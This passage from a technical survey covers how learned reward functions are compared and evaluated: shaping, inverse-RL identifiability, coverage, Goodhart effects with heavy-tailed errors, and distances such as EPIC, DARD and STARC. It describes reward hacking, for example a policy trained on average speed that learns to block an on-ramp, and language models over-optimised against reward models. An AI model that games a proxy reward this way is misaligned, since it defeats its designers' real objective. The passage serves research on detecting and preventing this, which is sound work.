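This result is consistent with the claim that a constant shift is harmless in endless tasks, because the shift here was not applied to every step. A finished episode is equivalent to staying forever in a final state with zero reward, and the shift did not change that zero. If the learned reward also gave 2 per step after the crossing, finishing would return about 16.6, again more than wandering.

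Real learned rewards can easily have this fault, because preferences between equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point. Researchers who use such a reward in a task that can end early need another way to set the zero point. Comparing returns over whole episodes of different lengths reveals the problem. For example, three walks of 4, 10 and 50 ordinary steps have undiscounted true returns of −4, −10 and −50 but learned returns of 4, 10 and 50, so the correlation is −1.

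A learned reward can rank single steps perfectly and still rank episodes wrongly, as we have already seen, and a high Pearson correlation does not rule this out either. Suppose three kinds of step have true rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and learned rewards of 1, 3 and 4. Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.93, but the agent will choose two middle steps (true return 4, learned return 6) over one lowest and one highest step (5 under both rewards). Ranking the steps correctly is enough only when the agent makes a single choice with a certain outcome and no later consequences.

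Varying starting states can also inflate a correlation. Suppose the two routes from X have true returns of 1 and 3, and the two from Y have true returns of 11 and 13. The learned returns are 3 and 1 from X, and 13 and 11 from Y. The learned reward ranks the worse route higher from both starts, but the correlation is 0.92 because both rewards give higher returns from Y than from X. That agreement doesn't help an agent that can't choose where it starts. Gleave and colleagues point out that shaping can move the Episode Return Correlation distance anywhere in its range when starting states vary.

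Comparing rewards on single steps can mislead in the same way when rewards differ more between states than between actions. For example, two states might alternate whatever the agent does, with true rewards of 101 and 99 for the two actions in one state and 1 and −1 in the other. If a learned reward swaps the two values within each state, its correlation with the true reward is 0.999, but an agent maximising it picks the worse action every time. Canonicalisation, which rewrites rewards in a standard form before comparing them, is meant to remove such differences between states when they don't affect the agent's choices.

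Some researchers instead measure the numerical gap between two rewards, usually as an L2 distance, the square root of the average (or, in some definitions, the sum) of the squared differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why a small distance doesn't guarantee similar preferences. If the true reward is 0.01 for the right action and −0.01 for the wrong one, a learned reward with the signs reversed has the opposite preferences but an L2 distance of only 0.02. Multiplying the true reward by 1,000 preserves every preference but gives a distance of 9.99. Rescaling both rewards to the same spread before measuring would expose the reversed signs, but not the swapped rewards in the previous paragraph, because there the reversed part is tiny compared with the rest of the reward.

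### What an expert's behaviour can reveal

IRL adds a further complication, because no amount of data will let it distinguish two rewards that produce the same behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown for a standard model of the expert. In this model, the expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Better actions are then more probable, but every action has some chance. Suppose we know the expert's action probabilities π(a | s), the environment, the discount and λ exactly. The theorem states that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that explains the behaviour and gives the expert the value v(s) in each state:

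f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')].

Here f(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. Changing v amounts to potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the change in v. So perfect knowledge of the expert's policy determines the reward only up to shaping.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, however long we observe the expert. Setting v to zero gives the simplest solution, λ log π(a | s), which depends only on how likely the expert was to choose each action. Adversarial IRL learns a shaped reward of this kind under ideal training.

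If we know λ, we can determine the scale of the reward in this model from the expert's choices, because doubling the reward would make the expert choose the better actions more consistently. If we don't know λ, we can recover the reward only in units of λ.

According to Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved essentially the same result in 2002 for models of people's choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended the identifiability results from finite state and action spaces to general ones, which include continuous quantities such as the position of a robot's joint.

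Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) combines results of this kind with the theorem on policy order and concludes that if the expert behaves as the model assumes, an algorithm based on that model is guaranteed to learn a reward that orders all policies correctly. In practice, people behave differently from the model, so the guarantee no longer applies.

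*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount stay fixed. Shaping changes every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, so the change cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's, and even the log-probability reward is enough to compare them.

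A successful run of IRL can therefore produce a reward that correlates poorly with the true reward step by step. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data. Two methods could learn the task equally well and still get quite different correlations because they picked different rewards.

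The choice matters if the environment changes. In the example with S, L, R and T, suppose the algorithm learns a reward for each action at S, 3 for turning left and 1 for turning right. The 3 includes the potential of L, where the left turn used to lead. Now a diversion sends the left turn to R as well. The true return is 0 for turning left and 1 for turning right, but the learned rewards are still 3 and 1, so left still looks better. Recalculating the shaping for the new next state would have avoided this error. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar point about traffic, that a reward that reproduces drivers' present routes may not predict how they will respond to a toll or a road closure.

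### Extra information that pins the reward down

One remedy is to observe a second expert with the same reward but a different discount. In the same example, before the diversion, an impatient expert with γ = 0.2 values the left-hand route at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 under the true reward and would tend to go right for an immediate 1. Under the learned reward, it would tend to go left for an immediate 3, so its behaviour shows where along the route the reward falls.

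Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two experts with different discounts, or in different environments, generally determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The true reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

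A deadline can play a similar role, because an expert's choices change as less time remains. Cao and colleagues showed that a single expert's choices can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, any reward at the deadline is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. In their small example, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The expert's choices over a horizon of seven steps determine the reward up to a constant.

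Economists usually assume instead that they know the reward for one action in every state, which fixes the one free number per state. In Kang's example, a model of bus maintenance, the cost of replacing an engine is known in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this assumption to a known average reward in each state. If the assumed value is wrong, the method returns a different reward from the same family, which explains the behaviour equally well but may do badly on a step-by-step agreement test.

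Many researchers instead require the reward to depend on the state alone, which can work only if the environment has the right structure. Here, two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can move to either in one step. For environments without randomness, Cao and colleagues proved that an expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The result also covers random environments in which each state has enough independent actions to distinguish its possible next states.

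The rabbit's 2×2 grid fails this test if the rabbit keeps moving for ever. Every move takes it from A or D to B or C, or back again, so the grid splits into two unlinked pairs. With γ = 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward in A and D and subtract 10 from the reward in B and C. Any walk from A then gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 over its first two steps, and each later pair of steps cancels in the same way. Every walk from B loses 10 in total. The rabbit's behaviour therefore doesn't change, although the difference in reward between neighbouring squares has changed by 19. Allowing the rabbit to stand still would link all four squares and remove the ambiguity.

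Adversarial IRL often uses a state-only reward for this reason. According to Kang, its recovery guarantee holds only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, the states are linked and fully covered by the data, and training reaches its exact ideal solution. If any of these conditions is not met, the guarantee fails, and a low step-by-step correlation may again be due only to shaping.

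## Which actions are scored, and what happens off the sample

An agreement test compares two rewards on particular steps, so its result applies only to those steps. The distribution they come from is called the coverage distribution. If the steps come from an expert, a high correlation means that the learned and true rewards match on what experts do. But an agent trained on the learned reward will look for the steps where that reward is highest, and the expert may never have taken them.

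### One action in a thousand

Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 actions, each a single choice with no later consequences. For 999 of them, the learned and true scores are equal and spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The remaining action has a true score of −10 and a learned score of 12. Pearson's correlation is 0.97, Spearman's is 0.99, and the two rewards order only 0.2% of pairs differently. But the action with the highest learned score has the lowest true score, so an agent that maximises the learned reward gets −10 when it could have had 9. Among the hundred or so actions with a learned score of at least 9, the correlation is exactly −1.

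This researcher has the bad action in the sample, where a scatter plot would show it. Someone who drew only 100 actions from the same distribution would miss it about 90% of the time, and would then find a correlation of exactly 1. They would need to draw about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of including it. If the coverage distribution gives the action zero probability, it won't appear in a sample of any size.

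In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network in a small grid world, directly on the true reward's values for steps taken by an expert. The learned and true rewards matched closely on steps from that environment. However, a saliency map, which shows which parts of an image a network's output depends on, suggested that the network had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, the learned reward's values were quite different from the true ones. An agent following the learned reward there would have gone to an object that destroys the goal, and its true return would have been 0.

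### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more systematically in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on true reward values, one from preferences between short clips, and two by adversarial IRL, of which one depends only on the state and the other also depends on the action. They wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand and made it deliberately misleading. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall.

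They compared each reward with the true one on three sets of episodes: one from a random policy, one from an expert, and one from a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 0.05 at each step. They also trained nine new policies on each reward and measured their average true return in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved.

Gleave and colleagues reported the Episode Return Correlation distance, D, which converts to a Pearson correlation by ρ = 1 − 2D². For example, a distance of 0.360 corresponds to a correlation of 0.74.

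| Reward | Correlation: random | Correlation: expert | Correlation: mixed | True return of new policy | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.88 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.86 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
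| Mirage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

No single pass mark would work across these columns. The reward learned from preferences scored 0.74 on expert data and trained a policy almost as good as the one trained on the true reward. The state-only adversarial reward scored 0.88 on mixed data and trained a very poor policy. Mirage scored at least 0.94 on all three sets and was among the worst rewards. On mixed data, the two good rewards scored higher than the three bad ones, so the ranking was useful there, but few researchers who saw 0.94 for a single reward would suspect that it was useless for training.

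The preference-based reward probably scores low on expert data because an expert's returns vary little, so small errors in the learned returns lower the correlation more. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.995 when the true returns have a standard deviation of 10 but 0.71 when the true returns have a standard deviation of 1, even though the learned reward is equally accurate in both cases.

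The comparison between the four learning methods was uneven. Regression and preference learning were trained on fresh steps from the coverage distribution, labelled with the true reward, while adversarial IRL was trained on 100,000 unlabelled steps of expert behaviour. The high correlations for regression and preference learning are therefore partly due to testing them on the kind of data they were trained on. That doesn't explain their good results with the wall moved, which are better evidence that the rewards they learned were sound.

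### Why the policy trained alongside the reward did well

In PointMaze, the companion policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, with true returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the other version. New policies trained on the same finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the steps the companion policies took, but unreliable on the different steps a new policy takes. This fits how the method works. Early versions of the reward push a clumsy policy towards the expert's behaviour. By the final version, the companion policy already goes to the goal, and training pushes the reward to be accurate only about what the companion does there. A new policy starts out clumsy, and the final reward has to guide it through behaviour that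 may have dropped out of the training data long before.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same pattern with rewards learned from an artificial judge's preferences. In Half-Cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the companion policy trained between rounds of collecting clips, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. Longer training produced better companion policies, but new policies trained on the rewards learned alongside them did worse. Clips from an eight-million-step run showed mostly good running, while those from a one-million-step run covered the whole range of performance. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward overfitted to good behaviour and so gave poor guidance to policies that were just starting to learn. The effect did not appear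 clearly in their small grid environments.

A grid environment showed what goes wrong off the sample. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The companion policies rarely left that room, so the data contained little about the other one. A neural network outputs a number for every state, and this one accidentally gave very high rewards to a few unvisited states. If the reward for one of those states was higher than any in the inside room, a new policy could learn to go there. Some new policies did much better than their companions, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

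Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, and every new policy then did at least as well as its companion. The average of five independent errors has 45% of the standard deviation of a single error, so an accidental peak is less likely to rise above the real rewards. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove a misleading pattern that all five learned from the same data. Averaging barely changed how well the companions did, so someone who looked only at their behaviour would have seen no reason to prefer it.

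### Agreement among the highest-scoring actions

A learned reward can mislead an agent even when the sample has no gaps. Each learned score equals the true score plus an error, so an agent that looks for high learned scores finds both actions with high true scores and actions with large positive errors. The harder it searches, the more the outcome depends on which of these is more common among the highest learned scores. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

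In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that when one keeps only the options with the highest measured scores, what happens to the correlation between measured and true scores depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the true score.

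If true scores and errors both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the top options falls slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. An overall correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million. This does little harm here, because the average true score of the selected options keeps rising, from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for the top 1% to about 4.5 for the top one in a million.

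If errors are exponentially distributed and true scores lie between 0 and 1, the correlation among the top options is exactly zero once the cutoff for being a top option exceeds 1. Every option then needs a positive error to clear the cutoff. When an exponential error is known to exceed some amount, the expected excess is the same whatever that amount is, so good and bad options clear the cutoff by the same margin on average. Searching further then neither raises nor lowers the average true score of the top options.

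Power-law errors are worse because very large errors are much more common, and the expected excess over the bar grows in proportion to the error needed to reach it. Suppose the error's density falls off as the fourth power of its size, true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the bar is at 3. An option with a true score of 1 needs an error of 2 and exceeds the bar by 1 on average, while an option with a true score of 0 needs an error of 3 and exceeds it by 1.5. Among the options that clear the bar, the worst therefore have the highest learned scores on average, and the correlation between learned and true scores is negative. As the bar rises, the average true score of the selected options first improves and then falls back to that of a random choice.

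If the true scores also follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses, and the correlation among the top options approaches 1 even though the error is heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case: selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for normal errors, and in one of their own examples with power-law true scores, the damage began only at a much smaller fraction. Still, a trained policy usually selects far more sharply than these limits, and an overall correlation of 0.9 doesn't show which kind of tail the error has.

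Another simulation modeled a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift with what they have seen. The measure used to choose the system's settings underestimated how strongly past content affected the user. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

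A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for moving too far from a starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed. There are then policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward, KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and almost no gain in true reward.

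A policy can raise its average learned reward with little KL divergence by producing extreme errors very rarely. Suppose the error has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, so that outputs with an error above 1,000 originally have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where an error above 1,000 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the KL divergence is about 10 in both cases.

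Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case, the true reward rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, if nothing bounds it. They then examined the scores of two language-model reward models. The larger reward model's scores on 16,000 pieces of text generated by another language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores on random text were harder to classify.

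Light tails are less reassuring if the error depends on the true score. In an example from the same paper, true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except when the true score lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true score, and the overall correlation between learned and true scores is about 0.52. But almost all of the very highest learned scores come from options with large errors and true scores of at most 1. Among these, options with true scores near 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold, so they make up a growing share of the selected options as the threshold rises. The average true score of the selected options therefore tends to 1 (not 0, as Kwa and colleagues state), whereas with independent normal errors it would rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some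 dependence between error and true reward explains why language models trained too hard on a reward model get worse even though the errors appear light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, the true score and the error are jointly normal and the true score varies more. However the two are related, the correlation still vanishes among the top-scoring options while the true score rises, an outcome they call benign. In the second case, large errors tend to accompany low true scores, and the average true score of the selected options falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer. With the selection threshold at ten times the smallest possible error, their approximation gives an average true score of 0.01 for one tail and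 0.0001 for a much lighter one.

This makes it hard to say in advance how far an agent can optimise a learned reward before the reward fails. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point beforehand without a mathematical description of the error, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their policy conclusion needs further premises about how such systems behave. Their argument about predicting failure also applies to the agreement test, because a sample of a thousand actions contains very little information about errors that occur once in a million. In a benchmark, though, researchers can let the optimisation run and score the agent's actions with the true reward.

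### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes coverage part of its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour in the task. A reward is a proxy for the true reward if the two have a positive Pearson correlation, r, over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

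Both halves of the definition are needed. Without the first, training on the true reward with its sign reversed would count as reward hacking, although nobody would consider that a reasonable proxy. The second sets a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't count. The definition doesn't limit how much the two rewards can differ where the base policy never visits.

In one example, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal driving. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so comparing the two rewards on human driving would not have revealed the problem.

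Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true return of any policy π that takes no step the base policy never takes:

(gain in true return) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and returns are averages per step. σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far π's distribution over states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of π's frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the steps π takes, minus 1.

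Suppose the base policy chooses at random among the 1,000 actions in the earlier example. A policy that always takes the action with the learned score of 12 takes it 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, so χ² = 999. Its proxy gain is 2.6 standard deviations, the square-root term is 7.5, and the bound allows the true return to fall by up to 5.1 standard deviations. It actually falls by 5.0. A policy that instead chooses at random among the hundred or so actions scoring 9 has χ² = 9. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 0.87 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.55. The correlation is 0.97 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far each policy moves from the sample.

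The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments where the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true return over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward |
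|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and the penalty turned each loss into a gain. The gain was small for pandemic lockdowns, where training on the true reward did far better. The results also show the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues could pick only because they knew the true reward. (For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for it.)

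The glucose task shows why an agreement test has to cover states as well as actions. The proxy reward in this task gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy in each state can, over time, take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Testing that policy's choices only in the base policy's states would miss the states those choices lead to. Penalising differences in action probabilities, which is standard for language models, did not improve on the base policy in this task.

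### Broader samples and impossible steps

The PointMaze results give some support for sampling actions more broadly. Besides return correlations, Gleave and colleagues used their own distance, EPIC, which ignores shaping and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random data and 0.00005 on expert data, so neither sample revealed its flaw. On mixed data the distance rose to 0.397, about the same as for the state-only adversarial reward. The expert actions in the mixture took the agent around the wall, and the random actions made it stray from the route to the goal.

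A narrow sample can be much worse than an imperfect mixture. Gleave and colleagues also confined a random policy to a tiny square that didn't contain the goal. When their results are converted to correlations between returns, the reward learned by regression, which trains good policies, scored −0.31. The state-and-action adversarial reward, which trains terrible policies, scored 0.63, and Mirage scored 1.00.

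At the other extreme, one can pick states and next states independently. This covers many pairs, but most of the resulting steps are physically impossible, like jumping across the maze in an instant. The steps don't join up into episodes, so one can't compute episode returns from them. EPIC still works, but it separated good rewards from bad ones less clearly. The distances for regression and the state-only adversarial reward were 0.036 and 0.572 on random episodes, but 0.398 and 0.541 on the independent samples. The regression model had presumably never trained on steps like these, so its scores for them were partly arbitrary. Those errors can't affect an agent unless the environment changes so that such steps become possible.

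The independent samples didn't expose Mirage either, and gave it a distance of 0.00006. A widely spread sample may still contain too little of the one small region that matters. The mixture exposed Mirage because it happened to reach that region, in a small maze where the designers had placed the trap themselves.

Sampling impossible steps also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most proportional to the EPIC distance multiplied by a constant K. K must be large enough that, for every step an optimal policy for either reward takes, K times the step's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under that policy. A task with 100 states, four actions and no randomness has only 400 possible steps, and sampling them uniformly keeps K to 400 or less. Sampling every combination of state, action and next state spreads the same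 probability over 40,000 steps, so K can be 100 times larger. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible steps.

Which steps are plausible depends on what the agent will do after training, and the researcher doesn't know that when choosing the sample. The surest way to include those steps is to train a policy on the learned reward and add its actions to the comparison. When Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the two rewards on such actions, all five environments showed a clear breakdown in agreement that hadn't been visible under the base policy. But this method requires the training run that the agreement test was meant to avoid.

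## Reward distances that correct the raw comparison

In the example with the states S, L, R and T, harmless shaping gave a good learned reward a correlation of −0.5 with the true reward on single steps. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several distances between rewards that remove such differences by rewriting both rewards in a standard form before comparing them. These distances differ mainly in which steps they use for the rewriting.

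### EPIC and how shaping cancels

Gleave and colleagues published the earliest of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It replaces the reward for each step with a canonical reward:

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')].

E means an average, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. So E[R(s', A, S')] is the average reward for taking a random action in s' and moving to a random state, E[R(s, A, S')] is the same average starting from s, and E[R(S, A, S')] is the average when the starting state is also random.

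Now shape the reward with a potential Φ whose average over states is m. The four terms change by

γΦ(s') − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s'), Φ(s) − γm, and γm − γ²m,

which add up to zero. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards, which is the formula from Episode Return Correlation, √((1 − ρ)/2), applied to steps from the coverage distribution instead of returns. Like that distance, it ignores positive scaling.

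The S, L, R, T example is small enough to check by hand. We use no discounting and draw the four states with equal probability. The true reward is 0 for impossible steps, such as L to R. The learned reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 3 at L, so it is 3 higher for every step into L and 3 lower for every step out of L, including impossible steps.

For the step from S to L, the true reward is 0. The average true reward is 0.75 for leaving L, 0.25 for leaving S and 0.25 overall, which gives 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. Under the learned reward, the same calculation is 3 − 1.5 − 1 − 0.25, which is also 0.25.

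| Step | True reward | Learned reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| S to R | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| L to T | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| R to T | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The Pearson distance is 0.87 before canonicalisation and 0 after it.

Gleave and colleagues give a similar demonstration on a 3×3 grid with two rewards called Sparse and Dense. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so their EPIC distance is 0 even though they look quite different on a plot. In PointMass, the estimated EPIC distance between two equivalent rewards was below 0.001, compared with 0.56 under Episode Return Correlation.

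They also tried a more direct method, which searches for the shaping and scaling that bring one reward as close as possible to the other. In principle this removes the same differences, but the search is only approximate, and it gave a distance of 0.58 between the equivalent PointMass rewards. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours, while EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

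In full, the regret bound from the previous section is:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K is the coverage constant. The bound applies to any environment for which K is large enough.

However, the bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. In the task with 100 states, four actions and 400 possible steps, no policy can lose more than 20 if every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9. With K = 400, the bound is 64,000 × D, which is below 20 only if D is below about 0.0003. That requires a correlation above about 0.9999998. Skalse and colleagues add that parts of the theory fail unless the scored steps come from the same independent draws as the canonicalisation. Meeting this requirement would raise K and loosen the bound further.

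The experiments are better evidence that EPIC is useful. For the four learned rewards in PointMaze, its distances varied by less than a factor of two between random, expert and mixed data, and the order of the four rewards never changed.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state. In the 100-state task, 39,600 of the 40,000 combinations are impossible steps. One wrong value among them has little effect. A formula from Gleave and colleagues implies that, with uniform sampling and γ = 0.9, an error of 100 in the reward for one step changes the correction to any other step by at most about 0.25. But as we have seen, a learned reward's values may be arbitrary on nearly all the impossible steps.

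Suppose the learned reward in the example above keeps its values on the four possible steps but is 0 on every impossible step. That change can't affect any agent. Yet the canonical learned rewards become 1.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.79, which is almost as bad as the raw comparison.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action:

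C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')].

S' is a state that the model predicts after a random action in s, and S'' is a state that it predicts after a random action in s'. In the example, the agent turns left or right from S with equal probability and stays in T for no reward. The canonical true reward for turning left is 0 + 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the canonical learned reward is 3 + 0 − 2 − 0 = 1. Turning right scores −1 under both rewards, and the two steps into T score 0. The distance is therefore 0, and the calculation uses only possible steps.

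DARD can still include some impossible steps. If L and R led to different places, the last term for a left turn would include a step from R to the place that follows L. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such steps are at least close to possible ones.

They tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. They measured the distance from the true reward to several other reward functions, then trained a policy on each. The table shows distances for data from random actions, averaged over five runs. Policies trained on the true reward returned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

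| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: true return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, with noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression, trained on possible steps | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
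| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards trained equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but EPIC put one of them 0.014 from the true reward and the other 0.690. The main difference between them was whether their training data included impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for Bouncing Balls that would make a learned reward unreliable on such steps, so EPIC's failure there is partly a result of that choice. In Reacher, which had no such inputs, EPIC still ranked the preference-based reward as closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward, although the preference-based reward trained a far worse policy.

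DARD ranked those two rewards correctly, but their distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, even though their policies returned 82 and 33. On expert data, it gave the ordinary regression reward a distance of 0.184, nearly three times that of the bad reward on random data. A researcher could use DARD to rank rewards on the same data, but these results don't support a fixed cutoff for an acceptable reward.

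Replacing the exact transition model with a learned one made little difference except in Reacher with expert data, where the distance for ordinary regression fell from 0.184 to 0.143 because small errors in the predicted states affected the rewards. DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as they do when time steps are short and the reward is the distance to a goal. Subtracting the averages then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise, as Wulfe and colleagues saw in PointMaze.

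EPIC's stricter treatment of impossible steps helps if the environment may change and make some of them possible. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same.

### STARC and the order of policies

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution, the harmless change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Skalse and colleagues defined a family of distances that does, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). Each member has the form

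d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

The function c canonicalises each reward, and n measures the size of the result. Dividing by that size removes scale, and m then measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere is not divided. The function c must be linear and may change a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two changes.

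The main example of c is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

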